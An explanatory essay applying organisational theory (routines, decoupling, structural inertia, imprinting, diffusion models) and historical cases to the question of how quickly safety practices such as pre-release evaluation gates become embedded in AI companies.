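# How quickly safety practices become embedded in AI development organisations

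## What counts as an embedded safety practice, and how its speed is measured

Companies that build AI try to prevent harm in many ways, including testing models for dangerous abilities, restricting access to model files, and watching for misuse after release. Some of these practices become routine, while others exist only in written policies or last until the person who cared about them changes jobs. How long a practice takes to become routine is more a question about organisations than about AI, and much of the relevant research comes from sociology and health care.

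A hypothetical case illustrates the stages. In January an engineer at an AI company proposes that no new model be released until a team has tested whether it can help users break into computer networks. In April the chief executive agrees and the company publishes the rule. Over the summer four people build the tests, run them on the next model and write a report, which a named executive signs. The model passes and is released on time, so the company has not yet had to choose between the rule and a launch date. The following spring a bigger model is three weeks late, a rival has just released one, the tests need another ten days, and the engineer who proposed the rule has left. If the company delays the launch to finish the tests, and nobody has to argue for the rule again, the practice is embedded.

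A rule like this is an evaluation gate. Nobody may train the model further, use it inside the company or release it until specified tests have run and someone with authority has accepted the results. An evaluation gate is one kind of safety practice, meaning any repeated activity meant to prevent harm. An organisation adopts a practice when it formally decides or publicly promises to follow it, which happens in April in the invented case. The practice becomes embedded later, if at all, once people carry it out by default, it has staff and authority, and it continues despite deadlines and changes of personnel.

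To become embedded, a safety practice has to become a routine. Michigan State University's *Organizational Routines* website credits Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland with defining a routine as a repetitive, recognisable pattern of interdependent action by several people. A safety-testing gate fits this definition because the testers, the engineers who hand over the model and the executive who signs all depend on one another. In *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, Feldman and Pentland (2003) argue that routines produce change as well as stability, so an embedded gate can gain new tests every few months and still be the same routine.

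Implementation science, the study of how proven practices get into regular use, offers ways to measure how far a practice has moved from adoption to embedding. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* sets out eight outcomes that Proctor and colleagues proposed in 2011, two of which apply well here. Fidelity is the degree to which people carry out a practice as its designers prescribed. Penetration is the number of cases that received the practice divided by the number that should have. If a company's release gate covered eight models in a year and six went through the full tests before release, penetration was 75 per cent. The two exceptions still need checking, because if they were the only releases behind schedule, the gate failed every time it came under pressure.

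Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, describe the longer path to permanence in three stages. In habitualisation, an organisation develops an arrangement to solve its own problem. Few outsiders know about it, and it may end when the person who runs it leaves. In objectification, decision-makers in many organisations come to agree that the arrangement is worthwhile, and it spreads. In sedimentation, nearly every organisation that the arrangement suits has it, and new staff take it for granted because they never knew a time without it.

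### What a frontier safety framework contains

AI companies usually set out their evaluation gates formally in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how a company tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) breaks the published frameworks into nine elements. Most concern thresholds, tests or consequences, and the rest cover oversight and revision of the policy itself.

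A threshold describes an ability that would make severe harm more likely, most often in biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. In version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and "Critical" if, among other things, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Tests have to draw out the model's full ability, or they will understate it, and the framework should fix when they happen, for example during training, before release or afterwards. Under OpenAI's policy, a "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one needs them while it is still in development. Reaching a threshold can also trigger tighter protection of the model's files against theft, or a halt to release or further development.

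Safety frameworks differ in how specific they are, and some contain no conditions for halting development. xAI required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry before release. OpenAI left the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, to its chief executive or a delegate, who receives recommendations from an internal advisory group. METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 and found that eight contained conditions for halting development and seven stated an intention to draw out models' full capabilities in testing.

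### Decoupling

Sociologists would call a safety framework part of an organisation's formal structure, the blueprint of offices, policies and procedures by which it is supposed to run. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why such blueprints keep growing when researchers had often found that daily work departs from them. Their answer is that the blueprints give organisations legitimacy. Modern societies share ideas of what a properly run organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths, meaning that people accept them as rational without checking the results. Their smallest example is the No Smoking sign, which a building is expected to have whether or not anyone enforces it. An organisation that adopts these ideas looks prudent, keeps the support of investors and staff, and can defend itself against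 charges of negligence.

A general rule fits some cases badly, and following it takes time. Managers could refuse the rule, shut out outsiders, admit openly that the structure does not suit the work, or promise reform, but each of these puts legitimacy or support at risk. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations therefore decouple the structure from the work, keeping the formal policy in place while people do something different in practice. They delegate the activity to professionals out of the managers' sight, keep goals vague and inspect as little as possible. Boards and government agencies help by taking the structure at face value. Decoupling does not require fraud, since staff may believe in the rule and work hard behind the scenes to get good results.

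Meyer and Rowan's argument is strongest where outsiders cannot easily judge an organisation's output, and protection from rare disasters is about as hard to judge as any output. An evaluation gate is still an awkward case for the theory, because it is itself an inspection. If they are right, companies under pressure will be more inclined to make a gate ineffective than to abolish it, so that the team still runs the tests and someone files the report, but no result could delay a launch.

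Tolbert and Zucker were not convinced that organisations normally decouple their formal structure from their work. They wrote that research had not established whether this happens regularly, or what it costs to set up a structure for show. They also found the theory puzzling, because if everyone knows that safety departments change nothing, it is unclear why having one would still impress anyone. This is less puzzling where outsiders cannot see inside an organisation, as is often the case with AI companies. But the point about evidence still holds, and a published policy proves neither that a practice is embedded nor that it is decoupled.

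### Four durations

"How quickly do safety practices become embedded?" can refer to several durations, which implementation research has been slow to separate. Balayah, Stavropoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Re-conceptualizing implementation outcomes of health innovations as modes or attributes*, extracted 55 labels for implementation outcomes from 53 publications and proposed treating depth, breadth and pace as separate attributes. *FAST* (2022), a framework for assessing how fast health innovations reach practice, starts from the premise that speed remains understudied. Measuring how quickly a safety practice becomes embedded requires distinguishing four durations.

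| Duration | Clock starts | Clock stops | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention lag | Someone first describes or tries the practice | One organisation adopts it | Dated proposals, prototypes and the first policy |
| Spread time | First adoption | Most of the relevant organisations have adopted | Dated adoptions, plus a list of those that could have adopted and did not |
| Embedding time | One organisation adopts | Its staff follow the practice by default, including under pressure | Test records, budgets, staffing, logs of exceptions, decisions on late releases |
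| Persistence | The practice is embedded | The practice lapses | Repeated observation across years and changes of leadership |

The best-known figure in the field shows how easily different measures of speed are confused. Health researchers often repeat that evidence takes 17 years to reach practice. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, reviewed 135 recent articles that cite the usual source, a 2000 paper by Balas and Boren, and found that 77 cited it for the 17-year gap. Balas and Boren actually calculated that use of a landmark finding grew by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year across nine clinical areas, and so took 15.6 years to reach 50 per cent. That total includes 6.3 years for the finding to enter reviews and textbooks and 9.3 more for it to enter practice. Because 15.6 is 50 divided by 3.2,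 the estimate assumes linear growth from zero and depends heavily on the chosen threshold. At the same rate, reaching 80 per cent would take 25 years.

Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, had already noticed that three studies reached 17 years by timing different things. One measured from original research to implementation, one traced generations of papers on the care of newborns, and one measured from a drug's discovery to its sale. They found 23 papers on time lags in health research, and only one study used implementation as its end point. *So what?* summarises more recent work by Khan and colleagues on five cancer-control practices, which took between 13 years (doctors' advice to stop smoking) and 21 years (mammography) to go from publication to implementation. These figures mostly combine invention lag with spread time. They do not isolate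 what happens inside a single hospital after it decides to change, which is the nearest equivalent to the question about an AI company and its gate.

Embedding time is also the hardest of the four to measure, because a practice can be confirmed as embedded only when it comes under pressure. A gate that has never been applied to a release running behind schedule may be embedded or merely untested. Some organisations adopt a practice but never embed it, so an average that includes only the organisations that succeed will make embedding look faster than it is.

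Measuring persistence poses a similar problem. A gate that began three years ago and still operates has lasted at least three years, but nobody yet knows how long it will last in total. *Embracing dynamic public health policy impacts in infectious diseases responses* distinguishes sustainability, a practice's likely long-term usability, from sustainment, its actual continued use. Only sustainment is evidence of persistence, so forecasts cannot replace the missing data. Tolbert and Zucker say that persistence is cut short by organised opposition from people whom the practice harms and by a lack of visible results. The lack of visible results seems to be a standing problem for safety work, because its success consists of preventing accidents.

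The fact that a practice has lasted also doesn't prove that it works. Morris and colleagues cite the preventive use of lidocaine after heart attacks, which doctors widely continued for 25 years without evidence that it was effective. Faster embedding isn't always better either. An AI company gains little by quickly embedding the wrong test, and Thomson and colleagues point out that nobody has established the best pace of implementation, and that some delay can leave room for adaptations that help a practice last.

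### Imitation, mandate and mobilisation

Organisations adopt practices in three ways. Imitation means adopting a practice because other organisations have, without an order or an organised campaign. A mandate is a legal or contractual requirement. Mobilisation is an organised effort in which leaders, staff, a profession or a government commit people and money to changing a practice.

Imitation can be a reasoned choice. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that separate organisations often end up alike when each deals rationally with uncertainty. On Tolbert and Zucker's account, each new adopter makes the practice look less risky to the next organisation, which then relies less on its own judgement of the practice's value. Mobilisation takes more work, because someone has to persuade organisations that they share a problem and then that a particular arrangement solves it. These champions often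 have a stake in the outcome. After the Second World War, for example, members of the new occupation of personnel management promoted formal hiring and appraisal procedures in American business.

These routes can combine, and one can lead to another. Meyer and Rowan observed that powerful organisations try to get their own procedures written into public rules, which can turn one company's practice into a legal duty for its rivals. Frontier safety frameworks spread by several routes. METR promoted the concept, and the first company published a policy in September 2023. A group of companies promised to do the same at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to have a framework. A company that published after Seoul may have been copying its peers, keeping a promise to governments or preparing for regulation. The publication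 date isn't enough to tell which, but internal correspondence or a budget line that predates the policy might be.

The route by which a practice reaches a company may also affect one duration more than another. A company can copy a rival's policy in an afternoon, but not its testing team or its executives' willingness to disappoint customers. Imitation could therefore explain why a practice spreads quickly between companies without changing how long it takes to become embedded in each one.

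For the same reason, a count of published policies measures only adoption. Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, but a count captures only the writing and publishing, because implementation and compliance happen inside the company. Meyer and Rowan expected the organisations in an industry to look alike on paper and differ in practice, so one would see a rising count whether companies were embedding their gates or decoupling them from practice. Telling the two apart requires test records, exception logs and the history of late releases, or an outsider with access to them.

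## Why organisations resist change: theories of inertia, founding and routine

The invented company that adopted an evaluation gate in April needed a few weeks to write and publish the rule. Getting engineers, testers and executives to follow it when a release is late takes longer, and sociologists and economists disagree about why. Some attribute the delay to competition between organisations, some to the circumstances of an organisation's founding, and some to the habits and bargains of the people who work there. Their theories lead to different predictions about how quickly the same gate would become embedded.

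Before the gate is introduced, the company's training team decides when a model is finished, and the product team sets the launch date and promises it to customers. A few safety testers get a copy of the model for two or three days and send comments, which the product team can ignore. Once the gate is in place, the testers get ten days with every model, and nobody may release it until an executive from outside the product team has accepted their results.

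### Selection and structural inertia

In the 1970s most researchers explained the structure of organisations as the result of adaptation by managers, who watch for threats and opportunities and adjust the structure in response. Hannan and Freeman, in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), proposed an alternative modelled on population biology. They accepted that leaders make plans and that organisations sometimes adapt, but doubted that this explained most of the variety among organisations. Their unit of study was a whole population of similar organisations, such as all the restaurants in a city. A population can change a great deal even if no member does, because some organisations fail and differently built ones replace them.

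How much this process matters depends on structural inertia, the tendency of an organisation's core features to change more slowly than its surroundings. Hannan and Freeman listed several causes inside the organisation. It has spent money on equipment and specialised staff that it cannot easily put to other uses, and its leaders hear only part of what goes on. Reorganising also moves resources from some units to others. The losers object at once, while the benefits are general and arrive later. In the example, the product team loses ten days on the next launch, and the company gains a lower chance of an accident that might never have happened. Finally, shared ideas about how things are done give opponents a principle to appeal to and prevent some options from being considered. Hannan and Freeman observed that few research universities would respond to falling enrolment by giving up teaching.

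Other causes of inertia are external, including legal barriers to entering or leaving a market and the risk of losing legitimacy. Hannan and Freeman added that a strategy that benefits one organisation may stop doing so once many competitors adopt it. A release gate has the opposite problem, because a ten-day delay could lose the company customers if its rivals launch on time but might do it little harm if they all wait.

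Hannan and Freeman assumed strong inertia in their 1977 article. They later derived it as a theorem in *Structural inertia and organizational change* (1984), as Hannan recounts in *Research*, an overview of his own work. They began with the premise that customers, investors and members want reliability and accountability from an organisation. Reliability means that the quality and timing of its work vary little, and accountability means that it can document how it used its resources and reconstruct the decisions behind an outcome. A temporary group of skilled people can often make a product once, but a permanent organisation offers both qualities. Organisations without them lose support and fail more often.

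Reliability and accountability in turn require a structure that stays nearly the same from day to day. Staff have to keep reproducing the same roles, lines of authority and channels of communication, and they do so by relying on routines and unquestioned assumptions. But those routines and assumptions also make the structure hard to change. Because outsiders reward reliability and accountability, the organisations that survive over time tend to be inert. A company can therefore be well managed and still be rigid, since rigidity is a by-product of the qualities that help it survive.

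This argument implies that an evaluation gate is hard to install, because it interrupts a release process that staff already reproduce without thinking, and that it should be hard to remove once they reproduce it in the same way. The gate also makes the company more accountable, since every release leaves dated test results and the name of the executive who accepted them. Hannan and Freeman expected the demand for accountability to be especially strong where a product carries substantial risk, as in medical care. The customers and investors of AI companies may not make that demand. If they reward the first company to release a new ability and forgive its errors, selection will favour speed, and the first step of the argument fails for this industry.

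### Age, size and core features

Hannan and Freeman used the same premises to predict that inertia rises and the risk of failure falls as an organisation ages, because its staff get better at reproducing its structure. They also assumed that inertia rises with size. Small organisations attempt change more readily, but they have fewer reserves and are less likely to survive the attempt. A company of 30 people could agree on the release gate in one meeting, while a company of 3,000 would have to alter handovers between teams that rarely meet. Hannan reports that many studies found the risk of failure falling with age, but that a 1994 study of his own found the reverse once it took account of changes in size.

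Their 1984 article also separated an organisation's core from its periphery. The core consists of its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and marketing strategy, in the broad sense of whom it serves and how it attracts resources. Peripheral features include the number of departments and levels of hierarchy, and the channels of communication. Organisations change peripheral features fairly easily, and these features can shield the core from outside pressure.

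The release gate could be a peripheral or a core change, depending on how much authority the testers have. Hiring four more testers and requiring a report adds a department and some paperwork, which is peripheral. Letting the results stop a launch moves authority from the product team to someone else, which is a core change. If the company wins customers by being first to market, the gate also affects its marketing strategy. Hannan and Freeman's theory therefore predicts that the company will set up the tests and the report quickly but be much slower to make the results binding.

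Their boldest claim is that changing the core makes an organisation more likely to fail for a time, even if the change is a good one. Reorganisation disrupts the routines that made the organisation reliable, and leaves it in something like the position of a new one. As an invented example, suppose a company has a 4 per cent chance of failing in any year. A core change raises this to 7 per cent in the first year, after which it falls by one point a year until it settles at 3 per cent. The first three years add six points of risk in total, the fourth adds none, and each later year is one point below the original rate. The lower risk therefore takes until about the tenth year to offset the earlier increase, and many organisations that make such changes will fail before then.

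*Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* (Hannan, Polos and Carroll, 2002) extended the argument to changes that set off further changes, and concluded that the added risk of failure grows with the significance of the change and with the time the organisation spends reorganising. The ten days of testing could set off further changes in this way. The training team would have to finish earlier, the sales team could no longer promise exact dates, and bonuses tied to launches would need new terms. The time needed to embed the testing would then depend mostly on these later adjustments, which nobody considered when the chief executive approved the rule.

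These conclusions are deduced from assumptions about how organisations work, which may not hold. The claim about core change has some direct support. In a study of nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley, Hannan and his colleagues found that changing the basic terms of the employment relationship disrupted firms and raised their risk of failure. An evaluation gate is a smaller change than that for most employees, though perhaps not for the product team.

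### The liability of newness and the imprint of founding

Even if inertia grows with age, a new company may not be the ideal place for a safety practice. In *Social Structure and Organizations*, a 1965 handbook chapter, Stinchcombe argued that new organisations, and especially new kinds of organisation, fail more often than old ones. He called this the liability of newness. One reason is that new organisations "generally involve new roles, which have to be learned" (quoted in *Liability of Newness*, a web page on the idea). Until people work out who does what, they lose time to confusion and conflict. They must also rely on strangers, whose competence and honesty they have not had a chance to observe. And the organisation lacks stable ties to customers and suppliers, who already deal with established organisations.

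A new AI company would face all of these difficulties with a gate. Nobody there has yet had the job of blocking a release, so the first testers have to work out what counts as a failed test and whom to tell. They must trust engineers they met last month to hand over the same model that customers will get. The company may have no customer loyal enough to wait ten days. A young company can therefore add the rule to its release process with little resistance, but its youth doesn't give it a reason to do so, and it can still struggle to carry out the rule the same way twice.

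Stinchcombe also argued that founders build organisations with the methods and social arrangements available at the time, and that organisations founded in the same period go on resembling one another. Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations*, a guide to the chapter, stresses that these initial forms often persisted despite efforts to change them. Most American college fraternities, for example, appeared in three waves, in the 1840s, the late 1860s and the first two decades of the twentieth century, and each wave kept features of its period. The last wave included fraternities that Black, Catholic and Jewish students founded with anti-discrimination goals.

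Later researchers named this effect imprinting. Stinchcombe offered three explanations for it: the original form may still be the most efficient for its purpose; tradition, vested interests and a justifying ideology may protect it; or the organisation may face too little competition for the form's defects to matter. A further explanation is that an organisation's features work in combination. If the invented company has built its sales contracts, bonuses and computing schedule around fast releases, introducing the gate alone may make all three work worse, even though a company designed around slower releases would do just as well.

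Imprinting implies that timing matters more than effort. A safety gate is easy to introduce by the time a company releases its first model, because no one has yet promised customers anything, and later arrangements grow up around it. Introducing the same gate five years later means displacing arrangements that grew up without it. The theory is vague about when the early period ends. Researchers now define imprinting in terms of brief sensitive periods, which might include later events such as a merger or a serious accident. But the idea predicts very little if any successful change can count afterwards as proof of a sensitive period, so empirical tests of founding effects have to fix the period in advance.

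### Routine as memory and as truce

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter attributed organisational stability to routines. Their 1982 book treats these as the organisational equivalent of a person's skills, according to AcaWiki's summary, *An evolutionary theory of economic change*. Much skill is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to describe it fully. Nelson and Winter argued that an organisation's memory consists largely of its routines, although the knowledge is ultimately held by individuals. Each person knows their own part and recognises the signals to begin it, and the group remembers the whole sequence by continuing to perform it.

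After a year of running the safety tests that gate a model's release, testers know which engineer can supply a version of the model without its usual safeguards, how early to reserve computers, and which strange scores mean that the test is broken. The manual contains little of this, so the company loses part of the routine when an experienced tester leaves. Testers also forget what they don't practise, and at a company that releases one large model a year, they go eleven months without practice.

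Nelson and Winter's second idea was that a routine is a truce. People in an organisation have conflicting interests, and ordinary work depends on a settlement about who decides what, how hard everyone works and how closely managers check. The parties never write down all the terms. Reopening the conflict would be disruptive and its outcome uncertain, so they avoid proposals that might reopen it. As a result, the organisation passes up changes that look easy and sensible from outside.

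The old release process was a truce in this sense. The training team decided what counted as "finished", the product team set the date, and the testers could comment as long as they did not obstruct. The gate upsets this arrangement. The product team loses most, because it must still keep its promises to customers but no longer controls the date. The testers gain power, but they also take the blame if a model they passed later causes harm. The chief executive, who could once leave the teams to settle disputes themselves, now has to back one of them whenever a release is late.

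If Nelson and Winter are right, how quickly a safety practice becomes embedded depends more on whether the company negotiates a new settlement than on its age or size as such. The company might stop tying bonuses to launch dates, or put the ten days into every schedule from the start so that the product team never has to break a promise. Agreement could come quickly if an accident has already discredited the old arrangement. An easier settlement would be to keep the gate but not let it affect the release decision.

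*Why are firms rigid* compared the performance of younger and older hedge funds before and after they launched new funds. It attributes the older funds' rigidity more to internal politics over which projects to choose than to outside partners or the cost of carrying out changes. This support for the idea of a truce is indirect, because the study inferred politics from patterns of performance.

### How routines change in use

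In a 2003 article, Feldman and Pentland disputed the view that routines mainly produce inertia. They borrowed a distinction from the sociologist Bruno Latour. The ostensive aspect of a routine is the general pattern, roughly what people have in mind when they say "the release tests". The performative aspect is what particular people do on a particular occasion. The general pattern guides each performance and helps people explain what they did. Each performance maintains or modifies the pattern. Circumstances are never quite the same twice, so people improvise, and some improvisations become part of the routine without any manager redesigning it.

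On this view, a written policy is an object that people consult, cite or forget, distinct from both the pattern and the performance. The testers and the product team may read the same page and understand the gate's requirements differently.

Suppose that the tests take the full ten days on the first release. On the second, an engineer hands over an early version so that testing can begin while training continues. On the third, a tester adds a new test after seeing an odd result. By the fourth release, the gate takes six days and catches more problems than it did at first. Small changes like these can also weaken the gate. If the executive lets one launch go ahead with two tests unfinished because those tests have always passed, staff may conclude that the rule permits this. A few releases later, the tests have become optional without anyone deciding that they should be.

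Feldman and Pentland's theory thus does not predict the direction of change, and it suggests measuring embedding time in repetitions. A company with eight releases a year has eight chances to work out the gate or erode it, while a company with one annual release has only one. Hannan and Freeman would expect two companies of the same age and size to change at similar speeds, other things being equal. If the company with more frequent releases embedded its gate sooner, that would favour Feldman and Pentland's theory.

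The two views of routines are closer than this contrast suggests. Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) point out that some scholars who compared routines to computer programs, including Nelson and Winter, also noticed that routines adapt. *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (2005), which Nelson and Winter wrote with Markus Becker and Nathalie Lazaric, describes routines as often "effortful accomplishments". Even keeping a routine unchanged takes work, so an embedded gate still needs people to maintain it.

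Part of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in method. Feldman, Pentland, D'Adderio and Lazaric noted in their 2016 introduction to a collection of studies on how routines change that such research relies heavily on ethnographic fieldwork, in which researchers watch people at work over a long period. An observer in the testers' office would notice the new test on the third release but could not say how typical the company was. Ecologists count foundings and failures across a population, often over decades, and would miss the new test. The tests could change every month while the product team keeps control of the launch date for years.

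### How much organisations adapt

Critics of organisational ecology object that managers redesign their organisations all the time. *Enhancing Organizational Performance* (National Academies, 1997) adopts this position, known as strategic choice, and credits it to Child (1972). It describes managers as interpreting and even manipulating their surroundings, and as changing their organisations mainly to fit new conditions and partly to suit their own ambitions. On this view, a chief executive who wants the gate can hire testers, rewrite the bonus scheme and replace the head of product, so how fast the gate takes hold would depend chiefly on how much the executive wants it. By around 1990 some ecologists had come to regard changes by existing organisations as no less important than foundings and failures.

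According to the 1984 wording quoted in *Organizational Ecology*, a summary of inertia theory, organisations seldom succeed in making "radical changes in strategy and structure" when their surroundings threaten them. The claim was always this narrow, so organisations can make frequent minor changes, or attempt radical ones and fail, without contradicting it.

Hannan and Freeman also answered that inertia is relative. A structure is inert when the organisation can reorganise only much more slowly than conditions around it change. Suppose the invented company needs nine months to embed its gate. If it releases a new generation of models every three years, nine months is quick. If the same company, with equally capable staff, releases one every four months, the gate will become routine only after two more generations have been released, and its tests may cover dangers that no longer matter most.

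This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because anyone can explain a late adaptation afterwards by saying that the surroundings changed faster. To test the claim, a researcher has to measure both speeds independently and decide beforehand which changes in the surroundings count. The argument from selection is also weaker in a young industry. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004) proved within their model that median inertia rises over time in a population that no new organisations enter. The AI industry is young and new companies keep joining it, so selection has had little time to remove the flexible ones.

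Hannan and Freeman pointed out that an existing organisation also competes with organisations that have not yet been founded, so its slowness to change is less of a handicap where founding a rival takes a long time. If the invented company needs two years to make its gate binding, but some of its former employees can start a company with a working gate in six months, the practice could become common in the industry before the older company has finished changing.

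## Statistical studies of how practices spread between organisations

The theories of inertia explain why a single company may need years to make an evaluation gate binding. When it starts also depends on what governments, rivals and professional bodies around it are doing. Most of the evidence on that comes from researchers who recorded when each of many organisations adopted a practice. Those dates measure spread time, but some researchers also compared what adopters did afterwards, which comes closer to measuring embedding. Four well-known studies cover city governments, wartime employers, hospitals and chemical plants, none of them much like an AI company.

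### Three pressures towards similarity

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that the state and the professions had replaced the market as the main cause of organisations in the same field becoming so alike. An older explanation was that competition forces every firm to adopt the most efficient form of bureaucracy. DiMaggio and Powell described three pressures that make organisations more alike.

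Coercive pressure comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy, and is strongest where one organisation depends on another. A law that requires a safety framework is coercive, and so is a large customer's refusal to sign a contract without seeing test results. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who cannot tell which arrangement works best copy an organisation that seems to be doing well. A company that has never tested a model for help with cyberattacks has good reason to start from a rival's list of tests, since writing its own would take longer and might be no better. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members share training and ideas about proper work and carry both to new employers. A safety tester who changes AI companies may expect the new one to have a gate, and complain if it doesn't.

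Mimetic pressure corresponds to imitation, and a mandate is the most formal kind of coercive pressure. Normative pressure is harder to classify. It can act through hiring, but it becomes mobilisation when a profession organises a campaign. A single adoption can involve all three pressures, for example when a company copies a rival's policy because a new employee recommended it and a law is on the way.

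DiMaggio and Powell's theory is about how similar organisations become, and it gives no estimate of how long this takes. One industry could reach a given degree of similarity in three years and another in thirty, and both would fit the theory, so comparing their speeds requires a model that includes time.

### A model of adoption over time

A short equation describes how outside pressure and imitation combine:

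dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

The Bass model, which Frank Bass used in 1969 to forecast sales of new products, can also describe how a practice spreads between organisations: dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N). M is the number of organisations that could adopt the practice, N is the number that already have, and dN/dt is the number of new adopters per year. The term p represents outside pressure on each remaining organisation, whether from a law, a campaign or a scandal. The term qN/M represents imitation, which is weak while few organisations have adopted and approaches its full strength, q, only as the last ones do.

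This example uses invented rates for an industry of 20 companies, one of which already has an evaluation gate. If the imitation rate, q, is 0.5 a year and there is no outside pressure, the gate initially spreads at 0.5 × 1/20 × 19, or slightly less than half a company a year. Half the companies have it after ln(19)/0.5, or about 5.9 years. If the rate of adoption from outside pressure, p, is 0.5 a year and no company imitates another, the gate initially spreads at 0.5 × 19, or 9.5 companies a year, and half the companies have it after ln(1.9)/0.5, or about 1.3 years.

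| Invented case, 20 companies | Years until 10 have adopted | Years until 18 have adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone (q = 0.5), one adopter at the start | 5.9 | 10.3 |
| Outside pressure alone (p = 0.5), one adopter at the start | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Imitation (q = 0.5) with slight outside pressure (p = 0.05), one adopter at the start | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| Imitation alone (q = 0.5), five adopters at the start | 2.2 | 6.6 |

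Spread by imitation is slow mainly at the start, when there are few adopters to copy. Going from 10 companies to 18 takes 4.4 years by imitation and 3.2 by outside pressure, a much smaller gap than before the halfway point. Persuading four more companies to adopt at the outset cuts the time imitation alone needs to reach half the industry from 5.9 years to 2.2. In this model, mobilisation and imitation complement each other more than they compete, because a campaign can supply the first adopters and imitation can then spread the practice to the rest. Schneiberg (2013) makes a related argument, treating social movements as political conditions for the spread of practices between organisations.

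The comparison between the first two rows is set up in a way that favours outside pressure, because a p of 0.5 applies in full from the first day while a q of 0.5 starts at a twentieth of its strength. A weaker outside pressure of 0.1 would take 6.4 years to reach half the industry, longer than imitation at 0.5. The calculation therefore does not show that mandates are faster than imitation in practice. Researchers would have to measure p and q to establish that.

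N counts only adoptions. If every company needs two more years to embed the gate after adopting it, the embedding curve is the adoption curve shifted two years later. If only half of the adopters ever embed it, the embedding curve levels off at 10 companies, however quickly the policies appeared.

### Why an adoption curve does not identify its cause

When organisations imitate one another, adoption follows an S-shaped curve that is slow at first, then steep, then flat as few companies are left to adopt the practice. Outside pressure that grows over time produces the same shape, so an S-shaped curve is not enough to show that organisations have been copying one another.

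Suppose that the companies in the industry of 20 ignore one another, while governments become steadily more worried about AI. The yearly rate at which each remaining company adopts a gate rises from 0.025 at the start to 0.25 after 5.9 years, then levels off towards 0.5. If the rate follows the right path between those points, the adoption curve matches the one for pure imitation at every date. No statistical technique applied to the curve can then determine whether imitation or government concern produced it.

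Max Weber illustrated the problem with people in a street who put up their umbrellas at nearly the same time when it starts to rain. An observer who didn't notice the rain might think they were copying each other. AI companies also face shared causes. Their models may become capable of something dangerous within months of one another, one law may cover them all, and a single accident may frighten every board of directors in the industry. Companies also differ in how soon they respond to a shared cause, which spreads out the adoption dates and makes the curve look even more like gradual copying.

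Knowing which organisations were in contact is of limited help in showing whether a practice spread between them. Companies that adopt a practice soon after their closest partners may have been influenced by them, but organisations that work closely together tend to be similar in the first place, so they may be reacting to the same event at the same time. Better evidence comes from cases where an outside pressure reached only some organisations, or applied to one practice but not to a comparable one.

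### Cities with and without a state mandate

American civil service reform is an example of the former kind. In the late nineteenth century, reformers wanted cities to hire staff through examinations and protect them from dismissal for political reasons, instead of giving jobs to supporters of the winning party. Some states, including New York and Massachusetts, required their cities to adopt these procedures. In other states, each city could decide for itself.

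In *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983), Tolbert and Zucker traced how cities adopted civil service procedures between 1880 and 1935, comparing cities whose state required the procedures with cities whose state did not. They also tested whether a city's characteristics, such as its size and the make-up of its population, predicted whether it would adopt the procedures in a given period. The procedures spread quickly from the state to its cities where the state required them, and gradually where it did not.

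Among cities that could choose whether to adopt civil service procedures, adoption before about 1915 was related to a city's characteristics, and Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early adopters were trying to solve their own problems. Later, the same characteristics stopped predicting adoption. Tolbert and Zucker argued that by then people expected a properly run city to have these procedures, so cities adopted them whether or not they had the original problem.

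The difference in speed is good evidence about the effect of mandates, because the practice, the country and the decades were the same in both groups. But this was not an experiment, and the states that imposed the procedures may have been those where reformers were already strong. Their cities might have moved faster than others even without a law.

The evidence for imitation among the other cities is weaker. The link between adoption and local problems would fade if cities were copying each other, but also if a national campaign pressed every city alike, and civil service reformers had been organising nationally since the early 1880s. The link could also fade because, once the most obvious candidates have adopted, the remaining cities are more alike, which makes it harder to predict adoption from their characteristics.

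The dates are those of formal adoption. A mayor whom the state had ordered to hold examinations might still find ways to appoint friends, so a fast-rising curve for the mandated cities could hide a good deal of decoupling between formal rules and actual hiring.

### Personnel departments and the Second World War

Tolbert and Zucker described how personnel managers promoted formal hiring and appraisal procedures in American business after the Second World War. *War and Peace* (Baron, Dobbin and Jennings, 1986) traced how those procedures had become common, and found that most of the growth came during the war. It used surveys by the National Industrial Conference Board, a business research organisation, which covered 2,452 firms in 1935, 2,700 in 1939 and 3,498 in 1946. The table gives the percentage of firms with 250 or more employees that reported each practice.

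| Practice | 1935 | 1939 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel department | 46.0 | 47.2 | 74.6 |
| Centralised hiring | 53.2 | 55.2 | 74.6 |
| Job analysis (a formal study of what each job requires) | 24.1 | 27.3 | 44.9 |
| Seniority rules | no data | 58 | 83 |
| Time and motion studies | 35 | 49 | little change |

The share of firms with a personnel department rose by about one percentage point in the four years before 1939 and by 27 points in the next seven. The 1946 figures for personnel departments and centralised hiring are identical, which suggests that the last survey no longer separated the two. If so, the jump in the first row is exaggerated. Centralised hiring gives a more cautious estimate, and its growth also sped up, from half a point a year to nearly three. Among firms with fewer than 250 employees, the share with a personnel department rose from 7 to 30 per cent over the war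 years.

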